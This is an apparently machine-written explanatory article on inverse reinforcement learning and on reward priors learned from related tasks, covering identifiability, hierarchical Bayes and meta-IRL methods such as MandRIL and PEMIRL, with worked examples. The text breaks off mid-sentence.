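# Reward priors learned from related tasks and from pretrained models

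## Why do demonstrations alone not fix a reward?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers what an agent is trying to achieve from a record of what it does. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an engineer instead writes a reward function, a rule that scores each situation or action by how good it is for the task, and an algorithm searches for the behaviour that collects the most reward. For many tasks, nobody can write that rule well. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) gives the example of a car merging into dense motorway traffic. A reward for matching the speed of the neighbouring car is easy to write, but finding the right gap to the cars in front and behind takes trial and error. Recordings of drivers who merge well are easier to get, and IRL fits a reward to them.

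Copying the drivers' moves directly avoids inferring a reward, but Arora and Doshi point out that even a slight change in the environment can make the copied behavior useless, while the preferences behind it carry over. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, connect this to the Lucas critique, an argument in economics that people's decision rules change with their circumstances, so predicting their behavior in new circumstances requires knowing their reward. Unfortunately, many different rewards fit the same recordings, and they can lead to different behavior in those new circumstances.

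A task is usually described as a Markov decision process. It has *states* (the situations that can arise), *actions*, probabilities for which state follows when the agent takes a given action, a reward, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that makes later reward count for less. A *policy* gives the action to take in each state, or a probability for every action. A *trajectory* is a sequence of states and actions, and a *demonstration* is a recorded trajectory of someone, called the expert, doing the task. In IRL the learner usually has the demonstrations and every part of the process except the reward.

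### From rewards to behaviour and back

Inferring a reward from behaviour requires a model of how rewards produce behaviour. The simplest such model assumes that the expert always acts optimally, and it constrains the reward only weakly. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) characterises all the rewards that make a given policy optimal. The all-zero reward is always among them, because it makes every policy equally good.

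Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a probabilistic model that is still standard. Write $R(\tau)$ for the total reward along a trajectory $\tau$. Then

$$P(\tau \mid R) = \frac{e^{\beta R(\tau)}}{Z(R)}, \qquad Z(R) = \sum_{\tau'} e^{\beta R(\tau')},$$

where the sum runs over all the trajectories the expert could have taken. The number $\beta$ (1 in the original paper) is the degree of rationality. At $\beta = 0$ every path is equally likely, and as $\beta$ grows the best path takes nearly all the probability. The name comes from the derivation: among all distributions over paths that match the average features of the demonstrations, such as miles of motorway or number of left turns, this one has the highest entropy, meaning that it adds no preference beyond what the match requires. The formula is exact when actions have certain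 outcomes. Otherwise Ziebart and colleagues multiply it by the transition probabilities, as an approximation.

"Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning" (2008) tests its model on GPS traces from 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers, covering over 100,000 miles of driving on a map with more than 300,000 road segments. The model's most probable route shared on average 78.8% of its distance with the driver's actual route, compared with 72.4% for a model that picks the fastest route. Any other reward that predicts the same routes would have earned the same score, so the result supports the model of behaviour but is little evidence that the learned reward is the right one.

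Many Bayesian methods apply the exponential rule to one action at a time. The probability of action $a$ in state $s$ is then proportional to $e^{\beta Q^*(s,a)}$, where $Q^*(s,a)$ is the expected discounted reward from taking $a$ and acting optimally afterwards. Someone who acts this way is called *Boltzmann-rational*. They choose better actions with exponentially higher probability, but don't always choose the best one. This action-level model can give different probabilities from a model that applies the rule to whole paths. In an example from Ziebart and colleagues with three equally good routes, the path-level model gives each route a probability of one third. The action-level model gives one route a half and the other two a quarter each, because those two start with the same action and split later.

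Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned the action-level model around with Bayes' rule. For a set of demonstrations $D$,

$$P(R \mid D) = \frac{P(D \mid R)\,P(R)}{P(D)}.$$

The *prior* $P(R)$ is the belief about rewards before anyone sees the demonstrations. The *likelihood* $P(D \mid R)$ is the probability of the demonstrations if $R$ were the true reward, and the *posterior* $P(R \mid D)$ is the belief after combining the two. A method with no explicit prior may well have an implicit one. Ramachandran and Amir proved that when the expert's policy is optimal and fully specified, Ng and Russell's algorithm returns the reward with the highest posterior probability under a Laplacian prior, which puts most states' rewards close to zero.

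### A cup, a laptop and three rewards

In *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025), a user demonstrates one path to a robot in a room with a laptop. The path is consistent with the user wanting the robot to stay close to the person, avoid the laptop, do both, or even move in curves. We can follow Bayes' rule step by step in a simplified version of this scene with invented numbers.

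A robot has to carry a cup to a person and can take five routes. One goes around the left side of a table, and the other four go around the right side, where there is a laptop. We consider three rewards and set $\beta = 1$.

Reward A is "reach the person". All five routes do that equally well, so each has probability 0.2. Reward B adds "stay away from the laptop", a penalty of 1.79 points on the four routes that pass it. Since $e^{1.79}$ is about 6, the left route is six times as probable as any other, so its probability is 6/(6+4) = 0.6 and each of the others has probability 0.1. Reward C instead adds "pass on the left", a bonus of 1.79 points for the left route, which gives the same probabilities as B.

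The user demonstrates the left route. With equal priors, the posterior probability of A is 0.2/(0.2+0.6+0.6), about 14%. Each further demonstration of the same route divides the odds of A relative to B by three.

| Demonstrations | A: reach the person | B: and avoid the laptop | C: and pass on the left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| 1 | 14.3% | 42.9% | 42.9% |
| 2 | 5.3% | 47.4% | 47.4% |
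| 3 | 1.8% | 49.1% | 49.1% |
| 5 | 0.2% | 49.9% | 49.9% |

The doubt between A and the other two is a shortage of data, and more data removes it. (The all-zero reward goes the same way. It gives all five routes equal probability, so a user who keeps choosing one of them soon makes it implausible.) The tie between B and C is another matter. Divide Bayes' rule for one reward by Bayes' rule for another, and $P(D)$ drops out:

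$$\frac{P(R_1 \mid D)}{P(R_2 \mid D)} = \frac{P(D \mid R_1)}{P(D \mid R_2)} \times \frac{P(R_1)}{P(R_2)}.$$

Two reward functions are *reward-equivalent* when they predict the same behaviour. B and C are equivalent in this room because every route has the same probability under both, including routes the user would take only by mistake. The likelihood ratio is therefore exactly 1 after any number of demonstrations, and the posterior ratio equals the prior ratio. Suppose the robot starts with odds of 9 to 1 for B over C, because people care about laptops more often than about left sides. After five demonstrations, the probability of A falls to 0.2%, as before, while B has 89.8% and C has 10.0%, so the odds of B over C are still 9 to 1. Equal priors would be just as much of an assumption. They would make a preference for left sides as plausible as concern for a laptop, and no number of demonstrations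 in this room would correct that.

In *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) compute a full posterior over rewards instead of a single best guess, because data are scarce and different rewards can explain the same demonstrations equally well. Their method is the first Bayesian IRL method that can train on raw pixels. Computing the posterior more accurately represents the uncertainty better, but equivalent rewards keep the relative probabilities the prior gave them.

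### Ambiguity that a changed environment removes

If the laptop is moved to the left side of the table, the four right-hand routes are now clear under B and have probability 0.24 each, while the left route falls to 0.04. Under C, the probabilities don't change. If the user now walks round the right side, each demonstration multiplies the odds of B over C by 2.4, so five demonstrations take B from even odds to nearly 99% of their combined probability. If the user sticks to the left, each demonstration multiplies the odds of C over B by 15, so a single one turns the 9 to 1 prior in favor of B into 5 to 3 in favor of C.

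In a single environment with $n$ states and $k$ actions, a reward that depends on state and action consists of $n \times k$ numbers, but a policy supplies only $n \times (k-1)$, because the probabilities in each state add up to 1. With 10 states and 4 actions, knowing the expert's policy exactly gives 30 numbers from which to recover 40. The missing 10 correspond to the long-run values of the states. Cao and colleagues proved that for any choice of these values, exactly one reward produces both them and the observed policy. We therefore cannot tell from choices in one unchanging environment whether the expert picked an action for its immediate reward or for the states it leads to.

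Demonstrations in two environments can separate these motives. Cao and colleagues showed that if two experts share a reward but face different transition probabilities, or discount the future at different rates, their policies together determine the reward up to an added constant, as long as the two settings differ enough. The theorem assumes exact knowledge of both policies and of the degree of rationality. When the settings differ only slightly, small errors in the estimated policies can cause large errors in the inferred reward.

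Other gaps of this sort concern things the expert never encounters, or encounters only as one possible result of an action. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that, with the starting conditions and dynamics fixed, rewards can vary freely on anything the expert has zero probability of encountering. And if a shortcut spills the cup half the time, the user's choices depend on the shortcut's average reward, so they do not reveal how bad a spill is by itself. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) uses this last gap to prove a theorem about inferring a reward in one environment and using it in another. For every state and action whose outcome probabilities differ between the two, one can choose any average reward in the new environment and find a reward function that produces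 it while fitting the training behaviour perfectly. The result needs rewards that can depend on an action's outcome as well as on the action, and it weakens considerably without them. Still, it casts doubt on the portability that Arora and Doshi list among the attractions of IRL.

None of this matters if the robot will only work in the original room, because B and C produce the same route there. Skalse and colleagues point out more generally that ambiguity is harmless whenever all the remaining rewards lead to the same result in the intended use.

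Another way to remove the ambiguity is to assume part of the reward. Economists, who study the same problem as dynamic discrete choice, often assume that the reward of one chosen action is known in every state, and typically set it to zero. In the classic model of bus maintenance, that action is "replace the engine". Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, gives a short proof that the policy then determines the rest of the reward. But the modeller supplies this assumption. If it is false, the recovered reward still predicts behaviour in the old environment and can go wrong in a new one. Adversarial IRL, a machine-learning method that trains a classifier to tell the expert's moves from the learner's, is designed to avoid such an assumption. Kang finds that it recovers the reward only if the reward depends on the state alone, actions have deterministic outcomes, the states are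 well enough connected and covered, and training reaches an exact equilibrium.

### Ambiguity that no behaviour removes

Some rewards stay tied wherever the laptop stands. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, described the main family. Pick any function $\Phi$ that assigns a number, the "potential", to each state, and add the difference in potential to the reward for every move from a state $s$ to a state $s'$:

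$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Along a path, these additions cancel because the potential of each intermediate state is added once and subtracted once. If the potential is zero where the task ends, only $-\Phi$ of the starting state remains, which is the same for every path from there. In the maximum-entropy formula, it multiplies the numerator and $Z(R)$ by the same factor, which cancels. In the cup example, suppose the robot earns a point for every metre it moves nearer to the person and loses one for every metre it moves away, without discounting. Every route from the kitchen to the person then collects the same extra total, equal to the distance at the start. So we cannot tell from the user's routes whether approaching has value in itself or only arriving does. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved the converse, that apart from a change of scale, any other alteration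 of the reward can change the optimal policy in some environment.

In a task without an end, adding a constant to the reward of every step is the special case in which all states have the same potential. If the task ends when the cup arrives, a bonus per step would reward delay, and the delay would be visible in the demonstrations.

Cao and colleagues' theorem that two environments are enough assumes that the state-and-action reward is the same in both. Potential shaping does not contradict the theorem because it breaks this assumption. The difference of potentials depends on the next state, so averaging it over the possible next states gives a different state-and-action reward in each environment.

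Demonstrations also cannot determine the scale of the reward, however many we collect. Rewards and $\beta$ enter the likelihood only as a product, so a laptop penalty of 1.79 with $\beta = 1$ predicts the same routes as a penalty of 17.9 with $\beta = 0.1$, if all other rewards grow tenfold too. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) describes the same problem in competitive games, where a very rational player with little at stake behaves like a very irrational one with a lot at stake. Estimating $\beta$ requires a known reward to calibrate against, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023). If we don't know what kind of mistakes people make, as well as how often they make them, we cannot separate their goals from their irrationality at all using behaviour alone.

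These ties cause fewer problems than the one between B and C. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that scaling and shaping together multiply the total reward of every path from a given start by a positive number and add a constant. This doesn't change the ranking of paths, so a robot that only needs the best path loses nothing. The ties do matter when someone relies on the reward values themselves, for instance to judge which of two users cares more about their laptop.

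### Where a prior can come from

A useful prior therefore has to distinguish rewards like B and C before anyone moves the laptop. Ramachandran and Amir wrote their priors by hand. For tasks with a clear goal, they suggested a distribution in which a state's reward is usually either very low or very high. For a dungeon adventure game, they built one that links the rewards of neighbouring states. Writing such a prior takes someone who understands the task and can express that understanding as a formula, and nobody can do this for every object on every table.

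Two other sources need less work by hand. The first is demonstrations of other tasks. A robot that has watched the same people carry plates, water plants and move chairs may learn that they avoid electronics on either side, and so start the cup task with odds like 9 to 1 in favor of that preference. The second is a pretrained model, a large model trained on general text or images before it is used for rewards. Such text often describes what people tend to want around laptops and full cups. Hwang and colleagues, for example, ask a language model which parts of the scene matter for a user's instruction.

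## How can demonstrations of other tasks become a prior over rewards?

Suppose the robot with the cup has already worked in eight other homes. The laptop stood in a different place each time, so the demonstrations showed whether each user had reward B (avoid the laptop) or reward C (pass on the left). All eight had B. Suppose also that a fixed share of people have B, the rest have C, and the robot initially treated every value of that share as equally likely. After eight cases of B, the expected share is (8+1)/(8+2), or 90%, so the robot enters the ninth home with odds of 9 to 1 for B, as the earlier example assumed. If only six of the eight users had B, the odds would be 7 to 3.

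Statisticians call this *hierarchical Bayes*. The learner needs a prior over rewards, doesn't know what it should be, and infers it from earlier tasks. Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf (2011), in *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning*, brought the idea to IRL. In their model each task $m$ has its own reward $R_m$, and all these rewards come from one unknown distribution $\psi$. A *hyperprior* $\eta$ expresses which distributions are plausible before anyone sees data. The demonstrations $D_1,\dots,D_M$ update $\eta$, and the prior for a new task is an average over the candidate distributions:

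$$P(R_{\text{new}} \mid D_1,\dots,D_M) = \int \psi(R_{\text{new}})\; d\eta(\psi \mid D_1,\dots,D_M).$$

In the cup example, $\psi$ is the share of people with B, and $\eta$ is the flat belief about that share. Different people doing the same job with different preferences can also count as different "tasks".

The hierarchical model allows users to differ and estimates how much they do. Fitting one reward to all the homes would fail if even one user preferred the left side, and fitting each home separately would ignore the data from the other seven.

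### Modelling an imperfect demonstrator

Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf tried two ways of linking rewards to behaviour. One, the *reward-policy prior*, assumes a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator with a separate, unknown degree of rationality for each task. That degree cannot be distinguished from the scale of the reward by behaviour alone, so they fix the scale by requiring rewards to be non-negative and sum to 1 over all states. Two users can then differ in what they care about and how consistently they act, but the model cannot represent one having larger rewards overall. The simplest version of the algorithm samples many combinations of rewards and rationality from the prior and weights each by the probability it gives to the demonstrations.

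They also found the exponential rule awkward and hard to justify, and their *policy-optimality prior* does not use it. The modeller only has to give a probability distribution over a tolerance $\varepsilon$, which describes how far from optimal the demonstrator is likely to be. For each $\varepsilon$, the algorithm spreads belief evenly over all rewards under which the demonstrator's policy loses less than $\varepsilon$ compared with the best policy. It then averages over $\varepsilon$.

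For instance, suppose the user's policy loses 0, 0.5 and 2 points under three candidate rewards, and $\varepsilon$ follows an exponential distribution with rate 1. There is a 39% chance that $\varepsilon$ is below 0.5, in which case only the first reward qualifies. There is a 47% chance that it lies between 0.5 and 2, and the first two rewards share this probability equally. All three share the remaining 14% equally. The posterior probabilities are 67%, 28% and 5%. The user's policy loses the same number of points under rewards that tie in a room, as B and C do, so they get equal belief here too, unless other tasks favour one of them.

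On a small chain-shaped problem with ten demonstrations in total, the multitask model's advantage over plain imitation grew as the number of tasks rose from one to ten. On randomly generated problems with one 50-step demonstration per task, the multitask model also improved with more tasks, while a model that assumed one common reward slowly got worse. In this second test, Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf drew the tasks from the kind of hierarchical model their method assumes, so the result is evidence that the inference works when that assumption is true.

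The method's main weakness is computational. Its inference is intractable even for moderately sized finite-state problems, according to *Multi-task Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Habryka, 2018).

### Grouping demonstrators by intention

A less demanding option is to assume that there are only a few kinds of demonstrator. *Apprenticeship Learning About Multiple Intentions* (Babeş-Vroman, Marivate and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of a driver who takes a safe trip to the store one day and rushes to work the next, with neither trip labeled. The algorithm alternates between estimating the probability that each trajectory belongs to each group and running IRL for every group with the trajectories weighted by those probabilities. The groups' frequencies then act as the prior for a new trajectory.

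This approach needs the number of groups in advance. Choi and Kim avoided this in *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Reward Functions* by using a prior that always gives some probability to a new group. After $M$ trajectories, the next one belongs to an existing group of size $n_k$ with probability $n_k/(\alpha+M)$ and starts a new group with its own reward with probability $\alpha/(\alpha+M)$. With $\alpha=1$ and groups of 12 and 8, these probabilities are 57%, 38% and 5%. In a driving simulation with three kinds of driver, Choi and Kim inferred the reward behind a new trajectory and measured how much reward a policy based on it lost. The loss was about 0.3 with their method and 0.41 with Bayesian IRL on that trajectory alone. It was 4.14 with Babeş-Vroman and colleagues' algorithm, even when Choi and Kim gave it the correct number of groups, because that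 algorithm tends to settle on a poor grouping.

Groups with similar behaviour remain hard to tell apart. The sampler in *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling* (Katupilla and Lakshminath, 2026) separated two kinds of demonstrator perfectly on a 100-cell grid. With three kinds, whose paths overlapped, it scored only 0.48 to 0.58 on a scale where 1 is a perfect grouping and 0 is chance. Most methods of this type also work only with a limited set of discrete states, according to the review in *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026).

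Gleave and Habryka's more basic objection is that, once the groups are formed, the algorithm solves a separate IRL problem for each. If one group likes gold, another likes silver and both avoid lava, the algorithm has to learn about lava separately from each group's demonstrations.

### Staying close to the average reward

Their own remedy is short enough to write down. Let $\theta_i$ be the weights of task $i$'s reward and $\bar\theta$ the average weights over all the tasks. For each task, the learner maximises

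$$\log P(D_i \mid \theta_i) - \frac{\lambda}{2}\,\lVert \theta_i - \bar\theta \rVert^2 .$$

The penalty is the logarithm of a Gaussian prior centred on the average task, and $\lambda$ is the prior's precision (one over its variance). A large $\lambda$ keeps every task near the average, and $\lambda = 0$ treats the tasks as unrelated.

Gleave and Habryka tested this on a 9 × 9 grid with cells of dirt, grass, lava, gold and silver. One simulated agent liked gold, another liked silver and a third liked both. The learner saw 1,000 demonstrations from each of two agents and a few from the remaining one. With two demonstrations from that agent, it found a near-optimal policy in all five runs, whereas IRL without the other agents' demonstrations needed at least 50 even in its best run. Pooling all the demonstrations to learn one reward worked for the agent that liked both metals but failed for the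 other two.

With very few demonstrations, the weakest and strongest priors tested both gave erratic results. The strongest probably did so because it tied the new reward too closely to the other agents' demonstrations. The right strength depends on how much the tasks differ, and the experimenters found it by trial and error.

The penalty doesn't work well for neural networks, because distance between weights is a poor measure of distance between rewards. A small change in some weights can change the reward a great deal, while a large change in others hardly matters. Gleave and Habryka instead learned a good starting point for the network. Another group independently worked on the same idea at the same time.

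### MandRIL: learning where to start

*Learning a Prior over Intent via Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Ratner and colleagues, 2019) first circulated in 2018 and is the origin of most later work on *meta-IRL*, which uses demonstrations of many tasks to learn how to infer the reward of a new task from few demonstrations. Its algorithm, MandRIL (Meta Reward and Intention Learning), adapts model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), which Finn, Abbeel and Levine introduced in 2017 for other kinds of learning.

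In MandRIL, a neural network with weights $\theta$ turns an image of the environment into a reward for every state. The goal of training is to find weights that produce a good reward for any one task after a few corrections, even if the reward they produce beforehand is useless.

1. *Inner step.* The algorithm picks a training task and takes a few of its demonstrations. It computes the rewards under the current $\theta$, solves for the maximum-entropy policy, and works out how often that policy would visit each state. Write $\mathbb{E}[\mu]$ for these predicted visits and $\mu_D$ for the demonstrator's actual visits. The gradient of the IRL loss, the negative log-likelihood of the demonstrations, is
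$$\nabla_\theta L^{\text{tr}}(\theta) = \frac{\partial r_\theta}{\partial \theta}\,\big(\mathbb{E}[\mu] - \mu_D\big).$$
A step of size $\alpha$ against this gradient, $\phi = \theta - \alpha \nabla_\theta L^{\text{tr}}(\theta)$, raises the reward where the demonstrator goes more often than predicted and lowers it where the demonstrator goes less often.

2. *Outer loss.* The algorithm takes other demonstrations of the same task, which the inner step did not use, and computes their loss $L^{\text{test}}(\phi)$ under the corrected weights.

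3. *Outer step.* It changes the starting weights $\theta$ so as to lower the outer loss, summed over a batch of tasks.

The outer step needs the derivative of the outer loss with respect to $\theta$, although that loss depends on $\theta$ only through $\phi$. By the chain rule,

$$\nabla_\theta L^{\text{test}}(\phi) = \big(I - \alpha\,\nabla^2_\theta L^{\text{tr}}(\theta)\big)\,\nabla_\phi L^{\text{test}}(\phi).$$

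The bracket measures how much of a change in a weight's starting value remains after the inner step. When the demonstrations determine a weight sharply, the second derivative is large, so the inner step undoes much of the change and the starting value matters little. When they barely constrain a weight, nearly all of the change remains. Training therefore mainly adjusts the starting values of weights that a few demonstrations can't determine.

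The second derivative is awkward in IRL because the predicted visits depend on the reward. When the reward on one path rises, the policy takes that path more often. Xu and colleagues' formula includes the effect of each reward on visits to the same state and action, but omits the resulting drop in visits elsewhere.

For a new task, the algorithm starts from the trained $\theta$ and repeats the inner step on the few available demonstrations. A planner then uses the corrected reward to choose actions.

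### Why a few gradient steps act like a Gaussian prior

Stopping early in this procedure acts as an implicit prior. Grant, Finn and colleagues (2018), in *Recasting Gradient-Based Meta-Learning as Hierarchical Bayes*, showed that for a loss that is quadratic in the weights, $k$ gradient steps from $\theta$ end exactly at the most probable weights given the data and a Gaussian prior with mean $\theta$. The step size, the number of steps and the curvature of the loss determine the prior's variance. MAML is then a form of *empirical Bayes* because it picks the single best prior for the training tasks, whereas Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf averaged over many priors.

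With one weight, this takes only a few lines. Let the loss be $\frac{h}{2}(\phi-\phi^*)^2$, where $\phi^*$ is the value that fits the new demonstrations best and $h$ is the curvature, or how sharply the loss rises on either side. Every step multiplies the remaining distance to $\phi^*$ by $1-\alpha h$, so after $k$ steps

$$\phi_k = (1-\alpha h)^k\,\theta + \big(1-(1-\alpha h)^k\big)\,\phi^* .$$

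A Gaussian prior with mean $\theta$ and precision $p$ gives a weighted average of the same form, in which $\theta$ has weight $p/(h+p)$. The two agree when

$$p = \frac{h}{(1-\alpha h)^{-k}-1}.$$

For curvature 1 and step size 0.1, this gives:

| Gradient steps | Weight on the start | Precision of the equivalent prior |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 9.0 |
| 5 | 0.59 | 1.44 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.54 |
| 20 | 0.12 | 0.14 |

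Suppose the training tasks put the penalty for approaching a laptop at 2 points, but a new user's demonstrations fit best with no penalty. Starting from 2, five gradient steps lower the estimate to 1.18, and twenty lower it to 0.24. The demonstrations have precision 1 in this example, so the prior outweighs them after five steps but has little influence after twenty.

The likelihood in IRL isn't quadratic even when the reward is a weighted sum of features, so for MandRIL the equivalence is always approximate. Xu and colleagues call it a coarse approximation for deep networks, and think the resulting weights are unlikely to be the most probable ones under any posterior. On one of their two test domains, they trained with one or three inner steps, but results on new tasks kept improving with up to 20. More inner steps correspond to a looser prior, so the outer loop optimised the initial weights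 for a tighter prior than the one that worked best.

One consequence for the cup does hold exactly. Suppose the reward has two weights, a penalty for passing the laptop and a bonus for going left. In the original room every route either passes the laptop or goes left, so the likelihood depends only on the sum of the two weights, and each gradient step changes both by the same amount. One route goes left and four go right, so the left route has probability $e^s/(e^s+4)$, where $s$ is the sum. If the penalty starts at 1.5 and the bonus at 0, that probability is 53%. Fitting a user who takes the left route 60% of the time raises the sum to 1.79, so the weights end near 1.65 and 0.15. The gap between them stays at 1.5 however many steps are taken. If the laptop now moves to the left side, the left route scores 1.5 points less than each of the other four, and its probability falls to about 5%.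 If both weights had started at zero, they would have ended up equal, and the robot would take the route past the laptop as readily as any other. So the learned start settles the tie between B and C, just as the 9 to 1 odds did.

### Sprites and houses

Xu and colleagues tested MandRIL in two simulated worlds. In SpriteWorld, an agent crosses a 400-cell map that the reward network receives as an 80 × 80 pixel image. Each task uses three of 100 pictures from the game *StarCraft*, which allows 161,700 combinations. One picture marks the goal, the other two are obstacles, and the agent prefers dirt to grass. Training used 1,000 tasks. For each test task, the learner received demonstrations on one map and then acted on a new map with the same pictures rearranged, so a reward that encoded only the demonstrated path would fail. A harder version used pictures that never appeared in training.

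With fewer than ten demonstrations, MandRIL lost clearly less reward than every alternative, even on the new pictures. IRL from random starting weights caught up at about 20 demonstrations. Two other meta-learners, which took the demonstrations as an extra input instead of following the IRL gradient, did well on the map they had seen but badly on the rearranged one. This is good evidence that the learned starting weights help when demonstrations are few and the task combines familiar kinds of object in new ways. But all the tasks share one structure (one goal, two obstacles, two kinds of ground), and the test used only 32 tasks.

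The other world consists of furnished houses from a dataset called SUNCG, with 1,413 tasks. In about half of them the agent has to reach an object or a room, and in the others it also has to pick something up and carry it elsewhere. The reward network sees a first-person panorama in which every pixel carries the label of an object class, such as "cup" or "bed". Training used 1,004 tasks. Another 236 tested new combinations of objects and places in the same houses, and 173 took place in new houses. The learner had five demonstrations of each test task. The success rates, in per cent, were:

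| Method | Same houses: all | Same houses: pick and carry | Same houses: navigate | New houses: all | New houses: pick and carry | New houses: navigate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the moves | 4.3 | 0.4 | 8.2 | 9.4 | 3.7 | 12.0 |
| IRL after averaged pretraining | 60.8 | 37.3 | 83.7 | 73.3 | 38.3 | 89.7 |
| IRL from scratch | 65.4 | 42.4 | 87.9 | 76.5 | 48.1 | 89.9 |
| MandRIL before adaptation | 20.7 | 6.0 | 35.3 | 25.3 | 4.3 | 34.6 |
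| MandRIL | 77.3 | 52.3 | 90.7 | 82.6 | 56.3 | 91.0 |

The overall success rates that Xu and colleagues report for MandRIL, 77.3% in the same houses and 82.6% in the new ones, look too high. The overall rates in the other rows fit a mix in which pick-and-carry tasks make up roughly half of the tasks in the same houses and a third in the new ones. The same mix would give MandRIL about 72% and 80%. Its lead over IRL from scratch would then be about 6 points in the same houses and 3 in the new ones, about half the lead in the reported rates. Nearly all of the gain is in the pick-and-carry tasks, at 8 to 10 points. On navigation, IRL from scratch already succeeds almost 90% of the time, so there is little room to improve.

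IRL from scratch does so well because it learns from more than the five demonstrated paths. The learner can see the whole house, about 2,258 panoramas on average, and every place the demonstrator could have gone but didn't is evidence about the reward. Before adaptation, MandRIL succeeds on about a fifth of the tasks, so its learned initialization is a poor reward until it is adapted to demonstrations.

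### When earlier tasks make things worse

Averaged pretraining trains one reward network on all the training tasks, then fine-tunes it on the new task. It uses the same earlier tasks as MandRIL, and it did worse than training without them, with 60.8% against 65.4% in the same houses and 73.3% against 76.5% in new ones. The same happened in SpriteWorld. This is *negative transfer*, where learning from earlier tasks makes performance on a new task worse.

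A small calculation shows how this can happen. Take a reward with one weight and two kinds of task. In tasks of kind 1, the best weight is 0 and the demonstrations are weak evidence, so the loss has curvature 1. In tasks of kind 2, the best weight is 1 and the curvature is 5. Averaged pretraining minimises the plain sum of the losses and gives a weight of 0.83, because the steeper loss has more influence on the sum. After five gradient steps of size 0.1 from there, the error is 0.005 on kind 2 but still 0.49 on kind 1, where a random start anywhere near 0 would have done better. The objective that MandRIL minimises (with the same loss for both sets of demonstrations) puts the start at 0.01 instead. Five steps then leave an error of 0.03 on kind 2 and 0.008 on kind 1. The better start is close to the best weight for kind 1 because gradient steps correct errors slowly on those tasks and quickly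 on kind 2.

Plain pretraining has done better in later comparisons with meta-learning. *On the Effectiveness of Fine-tuning Versus Meta-reinforcement Learning* (2022) found that, on truly diverse tasks, pretraining on many tasks and then fine-tuning did as well as meta-learning or better. It notes that meta-learning's earlier successes came from tests on variations of the training task. *Comparing the Efficacy of Fine-Tuning and Meta-Learning for Few-Shot Policy Imitation* (2023) found that multi-task pretraining beat meta-learning on three simulated walking and hopping robots. Both studies trained policies rather than rewards, so they don't directly contradict Xu and colleagues' results in the houses. But those results also come from tasks that are variations on a few templates, where one would expect meta-learning to do best. They are better read as evidence against one way of pretraining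 than against pretraining in general.

A learned starting point can also cause negative transfer. Hejna and Sadigh (2022), in *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL*, applied the MAML recipe to rewards learned from comparisons, where a person watches two short clips of a robot and picks the better one. They pretrained on ten simulated robot-arm tasks and tested on six new ones. Their method solved almost all of the new tasks with a twentieth of the answers needed by PEBBLE, a method that doesn't use earlier tasks. But when real people answered the questions, the advantage was less clear on the task of closing a door. The arm can shut the door by slamming into it, but the learned prior favoured gripping the handle first. Hejna and Sadigh cite this as a case where pretraining constrains the reward too much. They expect a reward trained from scratch to do better on tasks far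 outside the training range.

### A solvable world for every task

Every inner step of MandRIL computes what a near-optimal agent would do under a given reward, and where it would go. Xu and colleagues do this by dynamic programming, which requires a finite list of states and known transition probabilities. That is practical for 400 cells on a map or the floor plan of a house. A robot arm with continuous joints has no finite list of states, and they left unknown dynamics to future work. Their demonstrators were also simulated and followed the maximum-entropy model that the learner assumes, so the experiments don't show how human mistakes would affect the method.

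Gleave and Habryka tried to avoid needing a planner by meta-learning the initialization for adversarial IRL, which needs only a simulator to sample from. But on their simulated robots, ordinary adversarial IRL already performed poorly on single tasks with plenty of demonstrations, apparently because those tasks have several very different good solutions, and the meta-learned version had the same problem.

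Hejna and Sadigh avoid it differently, by training on comparisons. The loss for a comparison depends only on the total rewards of the two clips, so reward training requires no planning. This approach also suits reward models, the language models that score text answers. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) uses MAML to find starting weights that can be personalised with a few examples per user, and *Meta-Learning Preferences for Multilingual LLM Alignment* (2026) does the same across languages before adapting to a new one.

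For demonstrations, the requirement extends to every training task, so MandRIL has to plan in each of its 1,004 training environments as well as in the new one. Liu and Zhang (2026) argue in *Generalize and Guide* that this is often impractical outside simulation. Recordings of robots cleaning rooms with different furniture may exist, but someone would have to rebuild each room before a meta-IRL method could learn from them.

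## What if the other demonstrations are unlabelled or incomplete?

MandRIL needs a solvable copy of every training environment and demonstrations sorted by task. A household robot is more likely to have recordings from many homes, with no note of what each person wanted. It may also have many recordings of some people in some rooms and none of the same people in other rooms. Later methods each relax one or two of these requirements but add a different one.

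### PEMIRL: guessing the task from one demonstration

*Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Context Variables* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2019) introduced PEMIRL, which learns from demonstrations that aren't labelled by task. It represents the unknown task by a hidden variable $m$, a short list of numbers that might encode, for example, where the cup should go. The learner isn't given the $m$ for each demonstration, how common each task is, or the transition probabilities. It needs a simulator to act in, and it assumes that the tasks differ only in their rewards.

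PEMIRL trains three neural networks together. An inference network $q(m \mid \tau)$ guesses the task from a trajectory, a reward network $f(s,a,m)$ scores actions for that task, and a policy $\pi(a \mid s,m)$ tries to collect the reward. The reward and the policy learn by adversarial IRL, with the classifier

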